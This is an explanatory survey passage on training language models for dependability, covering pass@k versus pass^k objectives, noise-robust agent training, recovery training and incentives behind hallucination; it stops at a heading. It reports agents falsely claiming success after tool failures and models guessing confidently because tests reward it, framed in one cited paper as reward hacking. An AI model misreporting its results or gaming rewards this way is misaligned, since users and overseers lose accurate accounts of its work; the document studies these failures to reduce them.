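Let p be the probability that a model solves a task in one attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the mean reward, which equals p when success earns 1 and failure earns 0. A developer could instead maximise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The gradients, which give the direction of each training step, are

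$$\nabla\,\text{mean} = \nabla p, \qquad \nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla\big[p^k\big] = k\,p^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

For a single task, all three point the same way. But a model learns many tasks with one set of parameters, so it matters how much weight each task gets. With k = 8, the weights on ∇p are:

| p | Mean reward | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.83 | 0.0000008 |
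| 0.3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.83 |

Training for regular success therefore puts little weight on unsolved tasks, and training for occasional success puts little weight on nearly solved ones. Even model A, with a success rate of 0.7, would at first get less weight from pass^8 than from the ordinary mean.

With these weights, improving one objective can worsen another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training for pass@k can lower single-attempt accuracy. Suppose a training step raises p from 0.10 to 0.11 on a hard task and lowers it from 0.90 to 0.88 on an easy one. Average single-attempt accuracy falls, but pass@8 rises by about 0.04 on the hard task and hardly changes on the easy one. The easy task also becomes less reliable, as the chance that all eight attempts succeed (pass^8) drops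 from 0.43 to 0.36.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive where pass@k training ends up if a penalty, β times the KL divergence, keeps the model close to its starting point. If the starting success rate is p_ref, the final rate p* satisfies

$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta \log\frac{p^*(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}(1-p^*)}$$

The left side is the value of a little more success, and the right side is the cost of moving further from the original model. For the mean reward the left side is 1, and for pass^k it is k(p*)^(k−1), which can give several solutions, of which the best counts. With k = 8 and β = 0.5, a hard task and an easy one end up here:

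| | Hard task, from 0.10 | Easy task, from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.45 | 0.985 |
| pass@8 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.10 | above 0.999 |

Training for pass@8 stops at a success rate of 0.30 per attempt on the hard task, because at least one of eight attempts then already succeeds 94% of the time. Training for pass^8 abandons the hard task, because making it dependable would add more penalty than reward.

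### The last failures

The table shows what training should achieve, but an algorithm also has to find the failures. GRPO learns only from groups of rollouts that contain both successes and failures. When the success rate p is 0.5, more than 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain both. The share falls to 57% at p = 0.9, about 8% at p = 0.99, and below 1% at p = 0.999. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) calls this loss of signal the vanishing-advantage problem.

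When a group of eight does contain a single failure, that rollout has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has +0.38, so the update is strong but rare. In theory, GRPO gives more weight to nearly solved tasks. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO comes close to maximising arcsin(√p), where p is the probability of success, and this function is five times as steep at p = 0.99 as at 0.5. With groups of eight, however, the average weight at 0.99 is only about 1.4 times the weight at 0.5. The gradient ∇p also tends to shrink near certainty, because there is little probability left to move.

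Larger groups help, but the size needed grows quickly as the model becomes more reliable. At a success rate of p = 0.99, a group needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of including at least one failure. At p = 0.999, it needs almost 700. Each further "nine" of reliability therefore takes about ten times as many rollouts in this kind of training, whereas Rabanser and colleagues guessed that each would be about as hard as the last.

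Some researchers try to create the missing contrast. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes starting new attempts from the opening of a failed attempt, where the model is more likely to fail again. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests several other remedies, including adding imaginary rewards of zero to a group in which every rollout succeeded. Adding one such zero to eight successes gives each success a score of +0.35 instead of 0. On average this still raises p, but the model learns nothing about how it fails.

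### Is ordinary reinforcement learning already enough?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute over what reinforcement learning with checkable rewards adds to a model. It compared models' pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training, for increasing values of k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

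Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. Three further findings support this:

- On Minerva, the trained model solved more problems almost every time and fewer problems rarely, but it also had more problems that it never solved.
- The original model found the trained model's answers quite likely, so it could have produced them itself.
- During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems while pass@256 fell.

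Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's pass@k, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model solved 25 of these, and on 24 of them it reached the right answer through sound reasoning at least once.

People usually cite the paper as bad news about reinforcement learning. For dependability, it is mostly good news. Suppose training changes a model's success rates on two tasks like this:

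| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, one attempt | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Task 2, one attempt | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average pass@128 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Average pass^8 | 0.008 | 0.33 |

The model's pass@128 score has halved, but its pass^8 score has risen from near zero to about one in three. The task it lost was one it had never done reliably. If Yue and colleagues are right, ordinary reinforcement learning already trains models to be more reliable.

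Reinforcement learning turns only some occasional success into regular success. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including GRPO, by the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the original model's pass@256. On held-out problems of the kind used in training, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, so the trained models still did not regularly solve many of the problems that the original model could solve occasionally.

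#### The replies

Later results are mixed on how general the crossover is. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO beat its base model at every k up to 32. But the lead shrank from 23 points at k = 1 to 7 at k = 32, the result comes from one training run, and many of Yue and colleagues' crossovers happened at larger k. *CurveRL* (2026) tested the same small model with up to 1,024 attempts and found that GRPO lost ground to the base model, to varying degrees. Its own method, which weights problems differently, beat the base model in 9 of 10 comparisons and had better single-attempt accuracy than its rivals. This suggests that the loss at large k depends on the training objective and that reinforcement learning can avoid it.

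*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues the opposite on theoretical grounds, claiming that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. Its mathematical model treats training as moving probability among a fixed set of solution strategies, so it doesn't cover a language model that can learn a new one. That comes close to assuming Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

Another reply concerns the quality of the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves, under simple assumptions, that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely even though the reward checks only the final answer. The main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim, since the base model may already have been capable of the sound reasoning. Sound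 reasoning matters for dependability because a model that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning may fail when the question changes slightly.

The clearest exception so far involves agents. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained over many turns stayed ahead of their base models as k grew. The lead came mainly from better decisions right after a mistake. Given the same situation, the trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on a programming benchmark and 42.8% on FrozenLake, a simple navigation game. Right after a mistake, the figures were 67.3% and 65.7%.

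Differences in recovery rate compound over a long task. If an agent must recover from five mistakes and has a 40% chance of recovering from each, it finishes 1% of the time. With a 70% chance, it finishes 17% of the time. A base model may be capable of every step in a successful run and still almost never complete the whole run, which would explain why the trained agents stayed ahead.

An agent that recovers well from mistakes is more dependable only if it has time to recover and the mistakes can be undone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that the advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when they allowed agents fewer turns. They warn that this is a particular concern for financial or database operations.

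Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions, but both sides accept that it makes solutions a model can already produce more frequent. This second effect matters most for regular success.

### Objectives that attend to bad outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, offers another way to target failures. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it in the reinforcement learning stage. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the goal as

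$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big], \qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

where G is the reward for answer Y to prompt x, minus the penalty for moving away from the original model. This goal suits graded rewards, such as a score for politeness, where an occasional very rude answer does more harm than several slightly curt ones.

Pass-or-fail rewards suit it less well. Leaving out the penalty, the formula becomes

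$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right)$$

With α = 0.1, a task has no weight while p is below 0.9 and a weight of 10 above it. CVaR then acts like an abrupt version of pass^k, and another objective must first raise p to 0.9.

Penalising variance looks simpler but can lower the success rate on hard tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing, so a developer might maximise p − 2p(1 − p). The gradient of this objective is (4p − 1)∇p. When p is below 0.25, the factor 4p − 1 is negative, so training would teach the model to fail its hardest tasks every time. The consistency score from the first section has the same flaw.

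#### DVPO

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of risk to a different part of training. It builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network to predict the expected reward. DVPO's second network instead predicts a distribution of rewards for each token, described by 200 quantiles. If the 10% quantile is 0.2 and the 50% quantile is 0.7, for example, the network predicts a 10% chance that the reward will fall below 0.2 and a 50% chance that it will fall below 0.7.

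To limit the effect of wrong rewards, DVPO adds loss terms that keep the low end of the distribution narrow and let the high end spread out. A good answer mistakenly scored zero should then not lower the predictions too much, while unusually good answers should still influence them. DVPO updates the language model using the mean of the distribution, so unlike CVaR fine-tuning, which is described in similar terms, it doesn't train the model to avoid its worst outcomes.

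To produce realistic errors in the rewards, Zhu, Xi and colleagues took the majority vote of a model's own answers as the "right" answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on either science or mathematics questions. The table gives average accuracy on seven test sets covering both subjects:

| | Trained on science | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 35.3% |
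| PPO | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| PPO with worst-case value estimates | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Best other method | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| DVPO | 39.6% | 39.7% |

About three quarters of DVPO's gain over the untrained model comes from two small sets of competition problems, where a few answers make a large difference to the score. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the risk control. With science training, the average score was 36.4% without risk control, 39.6% at the chosen strength and 37.4% at twice that strength. These comparisons used the same test sets as the main results, so the chosen strength may be partly fitted to those tests.

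On customer dialogues, the untrained model scored 86.3%, compared with 86.8% after training with DVPO and 28.8% after training with GRPO. Under these noisy rewards, DVPO mainly avoided making the model worse. All of these figures are mean accuracies, so they are evidence that DVPO tolerates bad rewards, but they don't show whether a model trained with it succeeds more regularly on the same task.

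### Hardly anyone trains for pass^k

No published method appears to train a language model on pass^k directly. Recent research on training objectives mostly goes the other way:

- *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on pass@k and reports that larger values of k let a model solve more and harder problems.
- *F-GRPO* (2026) multiplies each group's scores by (1 − p̂)^γ, where p̂ is the share of rollouts that succeeded. With γ = 1, a group with seven successes out of eight keeps only an eighth of its weight.
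- *Beyond the Mean* (2026) minimises the expected number of attempts before the first success, which is 1/p. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 saves five attempts, while going from 0.9 to 1 saves about a tenth of one.

These choices suit researchers who have a checker, but they are close to the opposite of what a customer-service agent needs.

A few papers measure regular success without training for it. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) changes the credit GRPO gives to stretches of text that the model writes with little uncertainty, depending on whether the answer was correct. The method raised worst@32, the lowest score among 32 answers, by 6.1 and 7.8 points on two mathematics models. Worst@32 is the same as pass^32 when answers are simply right or wrong.

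*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives more detail. The method judges an agent's individual decisions by restarting a programming task from intermediate points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, eight attempts per problem gave these results:

| | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight | Some but not all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.9% | 53.8% | 18.7% | 35.1% |
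| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | 41.2% | 57.7% | 23.9% | 33.8% |

The share of problems solved every time rose by 5 points, but the share with mixed results across attempts (last column) hardly changed, at about a third. Some problems went from being solved sometimes to always, and others from never to sometimes, as we would expect from a general improvement in ability.

Training for pass^k would not be hard to set up. Matrenok and colleagues show that ordinary training can reproduce pass@k training if it multiplies the reward for success by k(1 − p*)^(k−1). A developer could try k·p^(k−1) instead, where p is the task's current success rate. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* found that gradually reducing k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. For pass^k, it makes more sense to start with the mean reward (k = 1) and raise k once the model succeeds more often than not on most tasks.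 This would direct training towards the nearly solved tasks. But reweighting can't add failures that the rollouts don't contain, so at p = 0.99 the developer would still have to run many more rollouts or find a way to provoke mistakes.

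## How can agents be trained for unclear users and failing tools?

One way to provoke mistakes is to train agents with unclear simulated users and tools that sometimes fail. Developers usually train them with simulated users who explain themselves clearly and tools that always work. An agent can then earn the full reward by believing everything it reads. Checking a result or asking the user a question only adds steps, so training doesn't reinforce either habit.

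Real users and tools are less cooperative. To measure how much this matters, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added noise to existing agent tests, including τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A language model altered the simulated user's behaviour or the tools' responses. The researchers tuned its instructions to do as much damage as possible to a strong model while leaving every task solvable. Here are the τ²-bench success rates of five of the 24 models:

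| | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% |

Tool noise hurt every model more than user noise did on this test. On VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shops and travel bookings, the two were about equally harmful. Qwen3-Max scores highest without noise but falls behind three of the other models with tool noise.

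Rabanser and colleagues found that most frontier agents cope well with failed tool calls, which usually produce an error message. AgentNoiseBench's tools also return wrong facts that look normal, which may explain the losses on that benchmark. Its noise is deliberately difficult, so everyday losses are probably smaller.

### How one bad response spreads

A tool's output stays in the agent's context, and the agent bases its later steps on it. Suppose a customer has two orders, but the database returns only the first because the connection drops. The agent concludes there is only one order, tells the customer so, and offers to return the wrong item. Each later step is reasonable given what the agent has read, so none looks like a mistake.

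An agent can also lose track of the task. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who wants to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders while the shop's tools intermittently fail. A small model, Qwen3-8B, verified the customer's identity, found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return.

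On 23 of the shop tasks, this model failed under noise but a version trained with noise succeeded. In 78% of these, the original model gathered all the information it needed but failed to take the final action. Chen, Cai and colleagues conclude that noise mainly disrupts the step from understanding to action. However, the original model had no reinforcement learning for these tasks, so training without noise might have fixed some of the same failures.

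### Adding noise in measured doses

Their training method, NoisyAgent, takes its inspiration from domain randomisation in robotics. It uses three kinds of user noise and four kinds of tool noise:

| | Example in a shop |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous user | "I want to send something back." |
| Inconsistent user | Asks for a refund, then for an exchange |
| Redundant user | Describes a holiday before mentioning the order |
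| Tool failure | An error message instead of the order |
| Incomplete response | Only the first half of the order |
| Misleading response | The wrong delivery date |
| Redundant response | The order, surrounded by irrelevant records |

A language model adds user noise before the task starts by changing how the simulated user behaves. It doesn't change what the user wants, because otherwise the agent could do the right thing and still get no reward. Tool noise affects randomly chosen tool responses during the task.

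For each task, NoisyAgent runs some rollouts with noise and the rest without, and applies GRPO's scoring formula to each group separately. Suppose three of four clean rollouts succeed but only one of four noisy ones does:

| | Scored together | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Failure without noise | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Success with noise | +1.00 | +1.73 |
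| Failure with noise | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Scoring all eight together would give the clean rollouts an average of +0.5 just because their conditions were easier. Separate scoring compares each rollout only with others run under similar conditions, so a success despite a failing tool counts for more.

Training starts without noise. For each kind of noise, the method tracks the gap

$$\Delta = \text{success rate without noise} - \text{success rate with noise}$$

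and makes that noise more common and more severe only when Δ falls below 0.05. If the model succeeds in 60% of clean rollouts and 50% of noisy ones, the noise stays at its current level. Once the noisy success rate reaches 56%, the gap is 0.04 and the noise increases. Noisy rollouts never make up more than half of the total.

This rule can add noise too early on very hard tasks. A model that solves only 4% of tasks without noise can't have a gap above 0.04, so the rule would add more noise even if the model hadn't adapted to any of it.

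### What the noise added

Chen, Cai and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the variant of GRPO that it builds on. They trained the GSPO models without noise and tested all the models on AgentNoiseBench and on the original, noise-free benchmarks. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average success rate over four attempts per task:

| | GSPO, noisy test | NoisyAgent, noisy test | GSPO, clean test | NoisyAgent, clean test |
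|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.8% | 36.4% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Airline | 32.5% | 38.0% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Telecom | 34.4% | 38.4% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Food delivery | 16.0% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 22.3% |
| In-store services | 15.0% | 16.3% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Travel | 2.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

NoisyAgent did better in every row, by an average of 3.8 points with noise and 1.3 without. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the average gains were 4.7 points with noise and 1.8 without.

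On retail tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning improved success more than adding noise to training did. GSPO raised Qwen3-8B's success on the noisy test from 24.1% to 31.8%, and NoisyAgent added another 4.6 points. The agent still scored 11 points lower on the noisy test than on the clean one.

To find out which parts of the method matter, Chen, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested Qwen3-8B on delivery tasks:

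| | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Fixed noise level, no schedule | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| No noise in training | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| No training | 11.8% | 13.8% |

Putting noise in every rollout removed most of the benefit of training and worked worse than using no noise, even on the noisy test. The clean rollouts are therefore essential. The schedule matters much less, since it added only six successes in 400 attempts. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, though, because without clean rollouts there is no gap to measure, so the schedule must also have worked differently.

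On noisy retail tasks, NoisyAgent also made fewer tool calls than GSPO, averaging 11.4 per conversation compared with 13.7. But its replies were about twice as long (4,248 tokens compared with 2,180), which gives customers more to read. The replies were also twice as long when there was no noise. The total text it generated rose by only about 15%, because the amount of hidden reasoning hardly changed.

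### How far to trust the result

The noisy test, AgentNoiseBench, closely resembles the training. Eight of the paper's twelve authors also worked on the benchmark, and both projects use nearly the same categories of noise. A separately tuned language model produces the benchmark's noise, so the exact wording differs, but the agent encounters cut-off and misleading tool responses in both training and testing. The benchmark also includes some users who drift off topic, which the training method does not list. The paper gives only total scores, not scores for each kind of noise, so it doesn't show whether the benefit carries over to these users.

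The environments are also synthetic. Language models play the users, create the noise and judge the results, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to real customers.

The paper is inconsistent about its training tasks. The main text describes newly synthesised tasks, but the appendix describes tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks used for testing. If the appendix is right, the models may have trained on the same tasks used to test them. This would also affect GSPO, so the comparison between the two methods would still be fair, but the gains on the clean benchmarks would be weak evidence of improvement on new tasks. The main text and the appendix also give different batch sizes and numbers of rollouts, so they may describe different versions of the experiment.

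Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The retail percentages correspond to 166 successes in 456 attempts for NoisyAgent and 145 for GSPO when the tests include noise, and to 217 and 212 when they don't. Five extra successes in 456 attempts are weak evidence that training with noise helps on clean tasks. The result is more convincing because the differences go in the same direction across domains and model sizes, but the paper reports no error bars and appears to repeat only the tests, not the training.

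Chen, Cai and colleagues report the average success rate and pass@4, but not pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed. On noisy retail tasks, NoisyAgent solved 70 of 114 tasks at least once and GSPO solved 62. On the tasks each method solved, NoisyAgent averaged 2.37 successes in four attempts and GSPO averaged 2.34. Given these totals, pass^4 could be anywhere from 0 to 28% for NoisyAgent and from 0 to 24% for GSPO. The method therefore made agents more robust to this noise, but there is no sign yet that it made them more consistent.

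### When tool errors make training worse

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, found that tool errors during training can do harm. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips with six search tools. During training, each tool call could fail at random and return a message that the tool was unavailable. They then tested the model with tools that always worked.

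A model trained with a failure rate of up to 5% did about as well as one trained without failures. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the final success rate was clearly lower.

A 10% failure rate is higher than it sounds, because an agent makes many calls. If each of n calls fails with probability q, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The example runs that Wu and colleagues used to prepare the model averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, about 38% of rollouts will include at least one failed call if each call has a 5% chance of failing, and about 62% will if the chance is 10%.

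One reason this result can agree with NoisyAgent's is that Wu and colleagues tested only with working tools, so they measured the harm of training with failures but not its possible benefit. The model trained at 10% might still have done better than the others when tools failed.

The other is that any rollout could contain failures, and the researchers don't describe keeping some rollouts clean or increasing the noise gradually. Their set-up thus resembles the version of NoisyAgent with noise in every rollout, which also did badly on clean tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent failures keep the agent from completing tasks, which leaves too few rewards to learn from. GRPO's scoring could add to the problem because it compares eight rollouts of the same task. One may succeed only because its tools happened to work, and training then reinforces its actions as if they had been better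 than those in the other rollouts.

The error message may also have trained agents to give up on searches they needed, because it described the tool as unavailable when a second call would have worked nine times out of ten.

The two studies used different models, tasks and faults, so this explanation remains untested. A direct test would add clean rollouts to Wu and colleagues' set-up at the 10% rate and then try the resulting agent with both working and failing tools.

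### Disturbing the model instead of its surroundings

In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add noise inside the model, rather than to the users or tools, with the aim of keeping agents working after compression. Companies often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run, either by removing parts of it (pruning) or by storing its weights less precisely (quantization). After quantization, one of the paper's shopping agents found the right product and chose the right colour and size. It then kept clicking on the size, 12 times in a row, until it ran out of steps without buying anything.

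Their method, SPrPO, multiplies each channel c in the model's feed-forward layers by 1 + ξ_c during training. The noise ξ_c is random, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_c = \frac{\rho\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat S_c}}$$

where ρ sets the overall amount of noise, m̂ estimates how much the model is currently improving, and Ŝ_c measures how sensitive the training objective is to that channel. A channel with four times the sensitivity score gets half as much noise.

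They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and measured how often it bought the right product:

| | Uncompressed | 6-bit quantization | 20% of channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.0% | 45.2% | 2.3% |
| Equal noise in every channel | 50.6% | 39.8% | 0.3% |
| SPrPO | 60.0% | 55.7% | 12.4% |

Carefully limited noise helped while a cruder version did harm, as with NoisyAgent. But equal noise slightly improved the uncompressed model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. SPrPO also made each training step 67% to 78% longer. Wang, Li and colleagues did not test unclear users or faulty tools, so their method may not help with either.

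Their experiment does give some idea of how much luck can affect this kind of training. Across three random seeds, scores from ordinary training on WebShop had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, about the size of NoisyAgent's gain on noisy retail tasks. The models and tasks differ, but repeated training runs would make NoisyAgent's results much more convincing.

### Showing an agent how to recover

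Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a recovery that the agent happens to attempt. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) supply examples of recovery instead. They took recorded runs of agents using tools, cut each off at its first failure, and had GPT-5 write a continuation that dealt with the problem, for instance by retrying, switching tools or stopping with an honest explanation. This produced more than 50,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, with extra weight on the recovery steps.

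PALADIN also has a lookup step when the agent is in use. It compares each error with a list of more than 55 known failures, finds the closest match and carries out the recovery action listed for it. The results for Gemma 3 12B show what each part contributes:

| | Recovered from failures | Completed tasks | Falsely claimed success after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.8% | 23.6% | 71.0% |
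| Trained only on successful runs | 32.8% | 57.4% | 31.6% |
| PALADIN without lookup | 61.4% | 57.3% | 34.9% |
| PALADIN | 89.7% | 78.4% | 17.5% |

The last column matters most to someone who relies on the agent, because a false claim of success hides the failure. The original model made such a claim after most of its failures.

Without the lookup, training on recoveries nearly doubled one model's recovery rate compared with training only on successful runs, but the model completed no more tasks. Llama 3.1 8B improved on neither measure. For two other models, training on recoveries alone raised task completion rates by 6 and 14 points over versions trained only on successful runs. The lookup accounts for much of PALADIN's advantage, and it is less likely to help when a tool returns a plausible but wrong answer, because there may be no visible error to match.

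The scores warrant some caution. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recoveries and graded the results, so its grades may be biased towards recoveries that resemble its own. The paper also gives two figures for Gemma's task completion, 87.4% in the text and 78.4% in the results table.

PALADIN's strongest competitor was CRITIC, an existing method in which a model critiques and corrects its own tool calls. CRITIC recovered from 76.3% of failures with the same Gemma model. Vuddanti and colleagues gave CRITIC access to the recovery instructions only 70% of the time, so part of PALADIN's lead may come from always having them. A developer who knows how their tools usually fail could therefore start by giving the agent a list of those failures and how to handle each, before paying for new training.

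## Can training teach a model to say how likely it is to be right?

Even PALADIN's agents sometimes failed, and an agent that fails does less damage if it reports that it is unsure. Model B from the first section could report low confidence on the tasks it can't do, or abstain (decline to answer). Ordinary training does little to reward either.

### Why guessing never loses

Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can guess a date and be right about once in 365 tries. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is never worse and is better whenever p is above 0.

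Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. Their argument has three premises:

- **Pretraining produces models that make errors.** Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Under simplifying assumptions, a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data.
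- **Popular tests give no credit for abstaining.** Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit at best.
- **Developers optimise for these tests.** They choose the data, methods and model versions that score well.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also encourages models to guess when unsure, since a wrong answer and an abstention usually both earn a reward of 0.

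*Innovation* (2026) points out a problem with an earlier version of the theory, which defined a "fact" as anything the source documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by letting any set of plausible statements count as errors.

The third premise is harder to defend, because the fact that guessing is rewarded doesn't prove that models guess for that reason. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them empirically. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both, but an honest reply to each is different.

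Developers can also resist the incentive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, quotes results from the GPT-5 system card (the safety report that accompanied the model) on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini, but a penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini anyway, so accuracy tests don't fully determine how developers train models. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was wrong more often than right.

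Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, though some people read the theory as proof that it is. For example, a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. The confusion comes partly from the word "calibrated", which in their theorem describes how well a model's probabilities for pieces of text match the training data, not the model's stated confidence. A model that always abstains on unfamiliar birthdays fails their test of calibration even though it never misleads a user about them.

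### Charging for errors

One repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer, and let each error cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is better only when this expected score is positive. Multiplying it by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore better exactly when p is greater than t.

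For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same threshold.

Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the question should also state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, with a penalty of 1 point per error. Stating the penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The gains for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were smaller.

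However, the models still guessed too often when they were told the penalty for a wrong answer. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so each would have done better by never answering.

Users also rarely state a threshold, and the right one depends on the use. Making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. Someone still has to decide how cautious the model should be when the prompt gives no guidance.

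### Training a model to abstain

The penalty can be part of a training reward as well as a test score. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a method called TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a value in between for abstaining. If that value is 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

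R-Tuning, an older method, uses supervised fine-tuning. The original model first answers each training question. It is then trained to give the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if its own answer was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This includes training the model on facts it didn't know, which may be risky. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination but later increased it.

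Rewards for abstaining can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and found that it fell into an "abstention trap" early in training. If a model gives six wrong answers to a question and abstains twice, the mean reward is −0.75, and GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training then makes abstaining more likely, although further attempts might have found the right answer. Once all eight rollouts abstain, the question provides no training signal.

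*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and finds that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can stop working too. The fix it proposes is similar to a method that rewards stated confidence instead of abstention.

### Rewarding honest confidence

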